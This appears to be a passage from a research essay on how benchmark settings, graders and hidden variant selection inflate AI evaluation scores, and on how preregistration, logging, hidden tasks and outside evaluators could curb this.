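| ReAct | Can reason in steps and use a calculator, a notepad and a text search | 75.1% |
| Critic | Answers, receives criticism from a second copy of itself, and may revise once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts, answers each part separately, and combines the answers | 68.6% |

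A "safe" answer is one the benchmark counts as good, such as a true answer on TruthfulQA. Map-reduce lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). That average combines very different results. On sycophancy, map-reduce hardly changed the average across the five models for which Gringras had usable data, but it had large effects on two of them. The next table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

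| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Map-reduce worsened Claude Opus 4.6's result by 16.8 percentage points and improved Llama 4's by 18.8. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third. Each percentage comes from about 500 questions, so both changes exceed five standard errors and are too large to be due to chance.

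If every developer reported its model's best result from the four set-ups, the average score would rise from about 34% to 40%, but the models would rank in the same order as with direct questions. Selecting the best result would distort comparisons between models more if only some developers did it. For example, DeepSeek scores 8 points below GPT-5.2 when both models answer directly, but DeepSeek's best score nearly matches GPT-5.2's direct score.

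Much of the damage from map-reduce occurred because the answer options usually got lost when a model split a multiple-choice question into parts. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option labels in 75 of the original questions, but in no more than five of the inputs at any one position among the parts. When Gringras restored the options in a separate run on 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. A report that map-reduce makes AI less safe would therefore partly reflect a software fault, much like the harness that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3.

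### Answer options, instructions and graders

Because the options had been lost, Gringras tested the effect of the format by having five models answer 220 questions twice, once with a list of options and once without.

| Test | With options | Without options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
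| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the multiple-choice options made models look safer on the three safety tests and less knowledgeable on MMLU. It also changed which model did best on sycophancy. With options, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%, but without them GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.0%. The scoring method also differed, because software scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones. The fall on MMLU is evidence that the judge was not lenient on every test, but it used separate instructions for each test and could have been lenient on some.

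Another experiment varied only the instructions, while each model passed its answer through the same chain of four calls. Compared with direct questions, strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ in all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models became more likely to say that a passage did not give the answer when it did. Similar instructions to check for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

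Most of these large effects are real differences in what the models wrote, but the choice of grader can change a finding even when the responses stay the same. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keyword search, although the registered plan specified an AI judge. When Gringras switched to the judge, four of five exploratory findings shrank, vanished, reversed or needed qualification. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points with the keyword search but rose by 3.6 with the judge.

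Gringras first described the study in a LessWrong post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and some of the numbers have changed since. The post reported a BBQ score of 83.0% with options, which put the effect of removing them at 16.2 points, compared with 4.8 in the later paper. The scores in the other four rows of the table have not changed, so Gringras probably rescored the BBQ answers. The post also said that the critic made models refuse fewer harmless requests, whereas the paper reports a slight increase in these refusals that could be due to chance.

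Small technical faults can distort scores as much as deliberate choices can. According to the post, a bug in the software that extracted answers produced a spurious gap of 48 points on one test, and Gringras found it only by reading the raw responses. The post also describes a joint exercise in late 2024, in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model with the same number of worked examples. They got different results, which they traced to how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write.

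### The same responses, analysed 402 ways

Gringras also used specification curves to see whether the conclusions depended on how the data were analyzed. The registered plan listed 29 kinds of choice and called for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. Gringras ran 18 in the main curve and 384 in a broader, exploratory one.

The main curve combines three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of handling answers that the software could not read. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 specifications. It also lowered safety in 249 of the 256 exploratory specifications that included it, significantly so in 233, so few specifications would have supported a report that map-reduce was harmless.

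The results for the critic are much less stable. In Gringras's main analysis, the critic lowered safety by 0.8 points. This drop was statistically significant but within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. In the exploratory curve, which covers five of the six models, 74% of the specifications showed a significant improvement. A researcher could therefore have published a significant result from the same study to argue either for or against using critics.

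Even one scoring choice can reverse the direction of a small effect. ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, which had the second-highest overall score with direct questions. Excluding that model reduces the effect of map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. The benchmarks also cover fairly mild problems, so the study cannot show how far scores on tests for dangerous abilities would move.

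### Choosing the best prompt

Searching for a better prompt seems to inflate scores less than these format changes do. Zhang and colleagues tested their correction for the winner's curse on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They searched for good prompts for each of eleven models, both by random search and with DSPy, a program that optimises prompts. They then compared several ways of reporting the result with a reference value close to the average performance of the shortlisted prompts.

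| Questions and search method | Highest score, points above reference | Prompt chosen on one half and scored on the other, points above reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Law, random search | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In the first three rows, about half or more of the middle column, which Zhang and colleagues present as optimism, is a real advantage of the chosen prompt over an average one. When they chose a prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, luck in the choice could not raise its score, yet it still beat the reference. The difference between the two columns, about 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better estimate of the winner's curse. It may be slightly too high, since the best prompt is harder to find with half as many questions.

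The distinction also affects how often tuning appears to mislead. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the tuned model beat the default prompt in 176 cases. Using the highest score led to the same conclusion as the reference in 109 of them, and using their own method did so in 167. But the reference weights prompts the same way as their method, which gives the method an advantage. In one case, the small model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt and 21.4% with the winning prompt. Prompts chosen on one half of the questions averaged 21.1% on the other half. The reference was 19.3%, below the default, so Zhang and colleagues count both higher results as wrong, although a developer who used the winning prompt would probably have gained from it.

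### Meta's 27 private variants

When scores change with the settings, developers can choose which to report, but this doesn't show that they have done so. The best evidence of what developers do comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' responses about their identity. They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

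*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, quotes the site's operators as saying that they had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4, as they had helped many other companies. Many hidden variants therefore existed. In digit-ratio research, by contrast, no critic has shown that a team took measurements it never reported.

However, Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of the private variants, so they could not check whether Meta released the one that scored highest, or how far its score exceeded the others. Yang and Chen write that Meta released the best of the 27, but the study they cite does not establish this. A company that tests 27 variants presumably looks at the scores, though it may also weigh cost, speed and results on other tests.

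To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit this noise by submitting several copies and keeping the highest-scoring one. In this case, the higher-scoring copy would have gained four places without being any better.

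The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real because the developer has found a better model, which LMArena considers a benefit of private testing.

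LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of votes, ignoring ties. The largest of 50 independent standard normal values averages 2.25, so under the winner's curse formula, an overstatement of 11 points implies a standard error of 11 / 2.25, or about 4.9. The scores of the two identical copies were noisier, with standard errors of about 11 points if their published margins are 95% intervals. For 27 equally good variants, the expected overstatement would be about 10 points with the standard error implied by LMArena's estimate and about 22 with the larger one.

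LMArena adds that the overstatement due to luck disappears as new users vote. If the chosen variant starts with 3,000 private votes and an overstatement of 11 points, 3,000 new votes roughly halve the overstatement, and 27,000 new votes reduce it to about 1 point. This is a good defence of a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but it doesn't apply to a fixed benchmark, where every new run uses the same questions, or help readers who see only the score announced at launch.

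In response to the criticism, LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer could test ten and keep most of the advantage, since choosing the best of ten variants inflates the score through luck about two-thirds as much, on average, as choosing the best of fifty.

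New votes also can't correct a score earned by a different model from the one released. According to the news article, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, and users wondered why the version they could download seemed worse. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". This is the clearest documented case of a developer choosing a variant to suit a leaderboard, though it does not show that Meta chose the variant by comparing private scores.

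In an early reply, the operators said they "only publish the score for the model they release publicly", so developers could not simply report their highest score. This policy stops a company from advertising one model's score while releasing another, at least when the operators enforce it. But the software developer Simon Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of models, release whichever scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

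Private testing may help developers beyond giving them more chances at a lucky score, since each variant also collects questions from real users that they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. If it did, it would persist as new votes came in, because voters would prefer the model's answers.

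Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues accuse LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, of offering private testing to a few favoured companies. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even if everyone had equal access, a developer that submitted one variant would be at a disadvantage against one that submitted 27.

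### Leads too small to need an explanation

Yang and Chen tried to work out how many leaderboard claims hidden selection could have undermined. They examined the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks totalling 28,659 questions. They took 394 pairs of models that were next to each other in the ranking and came from different providers, and divided the higher model's lead by the standard error of that lead.

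The lead was not statistically significant in 391 of the 394 pairs, even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the 1.645 needed. Among 394 independent, randomly chosen pairs of equally good models, the higher scorer's lead would have passed that threshold by chance in about 39. Only three did here because models next to each other in a ranking have nearly equal scores. The result is therefore weak evidence about models far apart in the ranking and no evidence of selection. Yang and Chen state that they make no claim about whether any provider tested in secret.

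Selection could matter only for the three leads that passed. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors no longer passes if its developer tried three variants. Even with no hidden variants, it fails if the calculation treats MMLU's subjects, rather than its questions, as the random sample. The second-placed model's lead of 3.26 standard errors still passes after a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants.

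The first-placed model's lead of 2.61 standard errors holds up after allowing for selection from 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants correlates at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more once the calculation allows for error in its own estimates. In every family of related public models that Yang and Chen selected from this leaderboard, the least similar pair correlated at 0.79 or less. The variants in a private family could be more alike, but outsiders cannot check.

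On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every test with 27 assumed variants. But a reader should treat most neighbours in these rankings as tied, whether or not their developers selected among variants.

### What a reader could detect

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the testing took place on a public website. Outsiders can't do this when a developer runs a fixed benchmark on its own computers. LMArena could determine whether selection occurred on its own site, since it collected the votes for the private variants and could compare the released model with the others. For most other benchmarks, only the developer has the records needed for that comparison.

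Published reports seldom state the settings behind a score. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked a basic detail, even though they required few details. For an ordinary test, they required only the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output, which were missing from 93.9% and 95.6% of results respectively. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also needed a plan of the evaluation and its limits, such as how long the agent could work, and both were always missing. Reuel and colleagues did not require the random seed, which a tester may need to reproduce a run exactly.

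Comparing scores from different testers is another way to look for selection. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This count does not show why they differed. The 5% threshold is not adjusted for random error, so two honest runs of a short test could exceed it. Selection by developers would make their own scores higher than outsiders' on average, but the 94 cases include differences in either direction.

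Fuller reporting would make published scores easier to check. On their project's website, Reuel and colleagues ask developers to disclose the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, the number of attempts and how the software handles long contexts. Such details would have helped readers spot the difference between OpenAI's harness and the official one on ARC-AGI-3.

These fields would not reveal a search among settings, because they describe only the published run. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pilot runs and commitments made before testing to other records, since most published reports don't mention them. A developer could fill in every field for a score of 76% without mentioning nine lower scores from other settings.

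## What preregistration would prevent in AI evaluation, and what it would not

A developer can publish a score of 76% and leave out nine lower ones because readers don't know which setting it planned to report. Preregistration would let them see which one. It would also prevent forking paths, because the developer would choose the setting before seeing any results. As in digit-ratio research, the plan has to be specific, which for a benchmark report means covering about a dozen items.

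### A registration for one benchmark report

The next table shows a registration that a developer could post before testing a new model, mainly on a 500-task coding benchmark. The model and the numbers are invented.

| Item | What the developer commits to | Selection it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release version, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files | Scoring several versions and reporting the best |
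| Benchmarks and subsets | All 500 coding tasks and all 300 questions of a science test, with both scores published | Dropping a benchmark, or its hardest tasks, after a poor result |
| Harness version | Version 2.4 of a public harness, with a command line and no web access | Switching harnesses or adding tools until the score rises |
| Prompts | The exact text, attached, with no worked examples | Rewording the prompt after reading the answers |
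| Attempts | Five per task, averaged | Switching to the best of five, or stopping after a lucky run |
| Computing budget | High reasoning effort, with 200,000 tokens and one hour per attempt | Raising the limits until the model leads |
| Grader | The benchmark's own software for code; a named model with attached instructions for science | Picking the more generous grader |
| Exclusions | Retry failed connections three times, then count a failure; count refusals as failures; remove no tasks | Discarding inconvenient failures |
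| Primary score | Average share of coding tasks solved, with a 95% interval | Headlining whichever figure looks best |
| Comparison model | A named version of one rival, with the same harness, budget and amount of tuning | Choosing a weaker rival, or running a strong one badly |
| Pilot runs | Fourteen for each model, on 100 practice tasks outside the benchmark, with the scores attached | None directly, but readers learn how much searching came first |
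| Deviations | Every change, with its date and reason, plus the score under the original plan | Quietly abandoning the plan |

A registered score can still be too high if the developer chose the setting using pilot runs on the same tasks. In the earlier example of ten equally good settings, reporting the best score overstated the model's success rate by about 2.2 points. Suppose the developer treats those ten runs as a pilot, registers the highest-scoring setting and runs it again on the same 500 tasks. The rerun removes the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in how well the prompt suits those tasks. If these two kinds of luck contribute equally to the differences between settings, the registered score will still be about 1.1 points too high on average. If the pilot runs use separate practice tasks, the expected overstatement is zero.

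The rule on deviations includes reporting the original score because disclosing a change may not show readers whether it affected the result. Richards and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they had replaced their registered regression but did not report its result. AI developers can usually run both versions because they can retest a model at any time.

Registering a plan stops a developer from dropping a registered benchmark later, and if the plan is public, readers can notice when a promised report never appears. Preregistration does less to control which benchmarks the developer chooses. A developer that has tracked a model's scores throughout training already knows which tests the model does well on, and can register only those.

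### Two protocols and a government draft

Vaccaro wrote a registration template for behavioural experiments on AI models, and most of it would suit a benchmark report. She asks researchers to name the exact version of each model, because a name like GPT-4 can refer to several versions. For a model they access over the internet, they also give the date of access, since the provider can change the model's behaviour without changing its name. They must give their prompts word for word. If another model grades the answers, they register its version, its instructions and what they will do when it refuses. They also confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

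Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried during development, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. If they plan to check a finding across several models or prompts, they must list them all beforehand and report every result. This rule would prevent the misleading claim in her anchoring example, in which a researcher reports three models whose results agree and omits the others.

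*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, presents a protocol for evaluating any AI system. Part of their case is that the largest developers' recent model reports contain very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. The protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator posts the plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase and, after the sixth, adds a final report explaining any deviations from it.

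The two protocols differ on when to do pilot runs. Vaccaro expects researchers to do them before registering and to disclose them. Carro and colleagues place them after registration, so readers can compare the original plan with whatever the pilots changed. Readers learn more this way, provided the evaluator had not already run tests in private.

Carro and colleagues also have evaluators explore the data before the main analysis and adjust the analysis plan if they find something unexpected. An evaluator who changes the primary score at this stage is letting the data influence the choice, although the final report should disclose the change. For a benchmark report, it would be safer to fix the primary score before exploring the data and allow changes only to secondary scores.

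The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses several of the practices, including documenting settings, tracking results and qualifying claims. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

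An evaluator who followed these practices would have most of the material for a registration. But writing down a setting differs from publicly committing to it before the test, and neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions preregistration. The draft was still the version in use in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cited it as an initial public draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers that builds on NIST's work.

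### Who registers AI evaluations

Few organisations seem to have taken up these ideas. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for compulsory preregistration in AI research, reports that the field's publication venues do not require it. Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to six example cases but name no organisation that has adopted it. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues cited the protocol as a manuscript still under review. Vaccaro names no users of her template either, though it is new.

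Government evaluators have moved closer to preregistration. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what members of the International Network agreed on after meeting in 2025, which included specifying what an evaluation is for before it begins but not preregistration. By July 2026, the glossary of the Network's guide described preregistration as "considered best practice" for AI evaluations. The entry is about teams reviewing and approving their experiments and draft reports before they get access to the model. It does not include publishing the plan, so a team could follow the advice and leave readers no better informed.

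Some individual researchers register their plans publicly. Gringras did so for the study of scaffolds and safety benchmarks, so readers could tell that the keyword search for refusals departed from the plan. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, also has a public registration and a list of deviations. The paper states that the registration predates the posting of the manuscript, but that does not by itself establish that the plan came before the data.

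None of these works names an AI company that has publicly registered a benchmark report before running the tests.

### Running first and registering afterwards

Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a digit-ratio plan was written before the data were analyzed, as the German panel's staff could for the study of self-employment. But a developer that tests its own model on its own computers could run ten settings and then register the best one, and no outsider could confirm which came first.

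Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilot runs, but argues that a dated record makes deception riskier and easier to detect, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs and code. Her argument is more convincing for a large company, where many employees would know that the record was false, than for someone working alone.

Vaccaro also answers Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She argues that researchers have more need to commit in advance when searching for a result is so easy. She compares this to meta-analysis, where reanalysing the literature is also easy, yet registries of planned reviews have wide support. She is right about the need, but researchers can just as easily search before they register, so her answer depends on their being honest about pilot runs.

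Benchmark organisers could release new tasks only to developers that had already registered their plans, so that no developer could try the tasks before registering. If a plan would reveal an unreleased product, organisers could keep it confidential until launch. They would need to publish how many plans each developer had filed, because otherwise a developer could file ten and reveal only the one that worked.

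### Tuning a model before the final test

Elicitation requires trying different prompts and tools, so a developer that fixed every setting at the outset might test a badly configured model. To avoid this, the developer can register which tasks it will use for tuning, how many settings it may try and how it will choose among them. Vaccaro allows staged plans of this kind if researchers set the rules beforehand. In one of her examples, researchers give the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%.

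*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a two-step form of preregistration for research that trains models to predict an outcome. Before training, researchers register the problem, the data, the measure of performance and the simpler methods they will compare with their own. They can then experiment freely while training and tuning, but they register their final method before opening the test data.

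The team watched six doctoral students in machine learning use this scheme to predict depression in American teenagers from survey answers. Jessica Hullman reports in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that several students needed reminders to specify their performance measures and how they would transform the data. They normally settled some of these details while training a model.

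The team then asked the students what they would have tried if the test score had been lower than expected. Three of the six described steps that could have made the final estimate misleading unless fully reported, such as retuning the model and running it on the test data again. The team had already explained preregistration and guided the students through the forms, so completing a registration does not guarantee that people understand what it is meant to prevent.

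The study had six students and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much registration would reduce inflated scores. There is more evidence from psychology. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies in that field tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Some of that difference may arise because researchers who choose to register are also more careful in other ways.

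Hullman warns against treating registration as a mark of good science. One student pointed out that people could lie about whether they had already experimented with the data, and she agrees that registration is still an honour system.

### Plans that go out of date

Several internal and external teams often work on one AI model's safety tests under intense time pressure, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). A developer may not have the final model until shortly before launch, and may need to repair the test harness after testing begins.

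A standing registration would reduce the work. The developer would register one set of rules for each benchmark it regularly reports, then add only the version and any exceptions for each new model. Readers could then see when the rules changed. For example, Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified score over five attempts per task for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. Averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise without raising its expected value, so this change was harmless in itself. A standing registration would also show whether Anthropic made its other changes before or after seeing the scores.

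If the harness fails during testing, a developer who has registered the evaluation can still repair it, and need not publish a score they know came from a broken tool as their main finding. But they must tell readers what they repaired and what the score was before. This disclosure would also expose the habit of looking for faults only after disappointing results.

### A registered test can still be a bad test

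A developer could keep every commitment in the table and still publish a misleading score if the model's training data contained the answers. Registration cannot remove this contamination, and it cannot make exam questions measure how useful a model would be to a hospital. A registered procedure likewise did not make the German interviewers' finger measurements precise.

Hullman gives an example in which the choice of question makes a model's predictions look much better or worse. If researchers ask whether a social-media post will get at least ten reposts, a model can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts do. If they ask how many reposts each post will get, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. Researchers could preregister either question and follow the plan exactly, but readers would get opposite impressions of how predictable reposts are, depending on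 which question was chosen.

Preregistration can make a bad safety test look rigorous. A developer that wants a low score for a dangerous ability can put little effort into finding it by registering a weak prompt, no tools and a short time limit. Reviewers therefore need to judge whether the plan is adequate before testing starts, and check afterwards whether the developer followed it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registration alongside other reforms for this reason. Registration is meant to stop developers from redefining the harms or the criteria for success once they have the results. Independent bodies would hold test material that developers cannot see, and independent evaluators would judge whether a test was strong enough to support the developer's claim.

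### Reporting every setting

A registered setting can be unusually favourable to a model even if the developer chose it before seeing any results. For example, the developer may have trained the model on prompts in the same style. Running all the reasonable settings would show how much the score depends on the setting. Vaccaro accepts that any single specification is arbitrary, and suggests that researchers register a set of specifications and a rule for combining the results.

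The earlier list of 1,440 specifications for one benchmark shows what this might cost. Changing the grader or the treatment of refusals mostly requires rescoring existing answers, so only 240 combinations need new answers. At the average price Artificial Analysis paid to test Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort, running all 240 on 100 tasks each would cost roughly $640,000. Changing one choice at a time from a standard setting would take only 12 runs and cost about $32,000. These runs would show which choices matter most, but they would not reveal a prompt that helps only at low effort.

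The Princeton researchers did something similar on a smaller scale. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times and varying the wording of requests and the format of data. AI agents often coped with technical failures but could still fail when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A preregistered test with only one wording would have missed this weakness.

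### Logging every run

Registration relies on the developer to disclose its pilot runs, but software can log them automatically. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs of every run and to label each log as debugging, development or final test. With a complete log, an auditor could find the nine lower scores even if the developer registered the highest-scoring setting after seeing the results.

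A developer that keeps its own log could delete or withhold it. A log is more trustworthy when someone else keeps it, as LMArena did for Meta's private variants. Even a complete log does not reveal forking paths, which are analysis choices that would have been different if the data had been different. Preregistration can block these if the plan fixes the scoring rule.

### Keeping some tasks hidden

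Preregistration does not prevent contamination or prompts that happen to suit the public questions, but hidden tasks protect against both. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST announced in July 2026, in which developers cannot see the test data. The programme begins with models that interpret images, and covers quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Organisers of such tests still have to limit how many variants each developer can submit.

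Holding back part of an existing benchmark makes the final score less precise. If the developer in the earlier example tunes on 375 of the 500 tasks and keeps 125 for the final score, the standard error doubles from about 2 points to about 4. In this example, the best of ten scores on all 500 tasks is inflated but still more accurate than a single score on the 125 held-out tasks. Its root-mean-square error would be about 2.8 points, including the overstatement, compared with about 4.1 for the held-out score.

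However, the inflated score would be too high about ten times in eleven, while the held-out score would be equally likely to be too high or too low. This bias matters when readers compare developers that did different amounts of tuning. Writing more tasks for the final test would avoid the loss of precision, if the developer or the benchmark's organisers can afford it.

### Publishing a standard score beside the developer's own

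A developer can register its own harness, follow the plan and still publish an unfair comparison. Even if OpenAI had registered its ARC-AGI-3 harness months in advance, its launch table would have compared GPT-6 Astra in that harness with GPT-5.6 Sol in the official one. A rule requiring every model to be scored in a shared harness as well would have given readers a like-for-like comparison.

The gap between a model's two scores would also show how much the result depends on the harness. ARC Prize published both scores for GPT-6 Astra, so reporting both is feasible. But a shared harness may suit one company's models better than another's, and a developer can still try many versions of its own harness unless it registers one version in advance or uses separate tasks for tuning.

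### Standards for the final report

STREAM sets out how developers should report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They want developers to describe the model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods and computing limits, and to give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. These details give readers a better chance of spotting a weak safety test that a developer registered and carried out exactly as planned.

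McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report results from alternative test conditions, or to state that they tested none, partly to discourage cherry-picking. Preregistration does not require this for conditions outside the registered plan. Their rule covers major changes that matter for safety, such as removing safeguards or adding tools. Variations in how the model generates its answers usually do not count, so a developer could comply without reporting every setting it tried.

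Under STREAM, developers should state what results would have changed their conclusions and whether they preregistered those conditions. A developer that had preregistered nothing could still meet this part of the standard by saying so, which would at least inform readers.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) used STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that all three companies had used versions of the same virology test but reported it differently. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but left out human scores for comparison, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did not give labelled intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. These differences make the three scores harder to compare,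 but they are not evidence that anyone selected a favourable result.

### Handing the test to outsiders

Under a registered plan, the developer still writes the test, runs it and judges the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says that no change of method can resolve this conflict of interest, and recommends independent evaluation instead. Outside evaluators can choose benchmarks that the developer would have avoided and put equal effort into testing the developer's model and its rivals.

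Outside evaluators also choose what to publish, and they may depend on developers for early access to models. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and its own rules on independence and transparency. It has published reports separately from developers, and plans to keep doing so when this is "necessary and helpful" for transparency and integrity. SecureBio may have good reasons to withhold a report on biological risks, but this policy lets it see the results before deciding whether to publish. If it publicly registered each assessment beforehand, even without the sensitive details, readers would know how many reports to expect.
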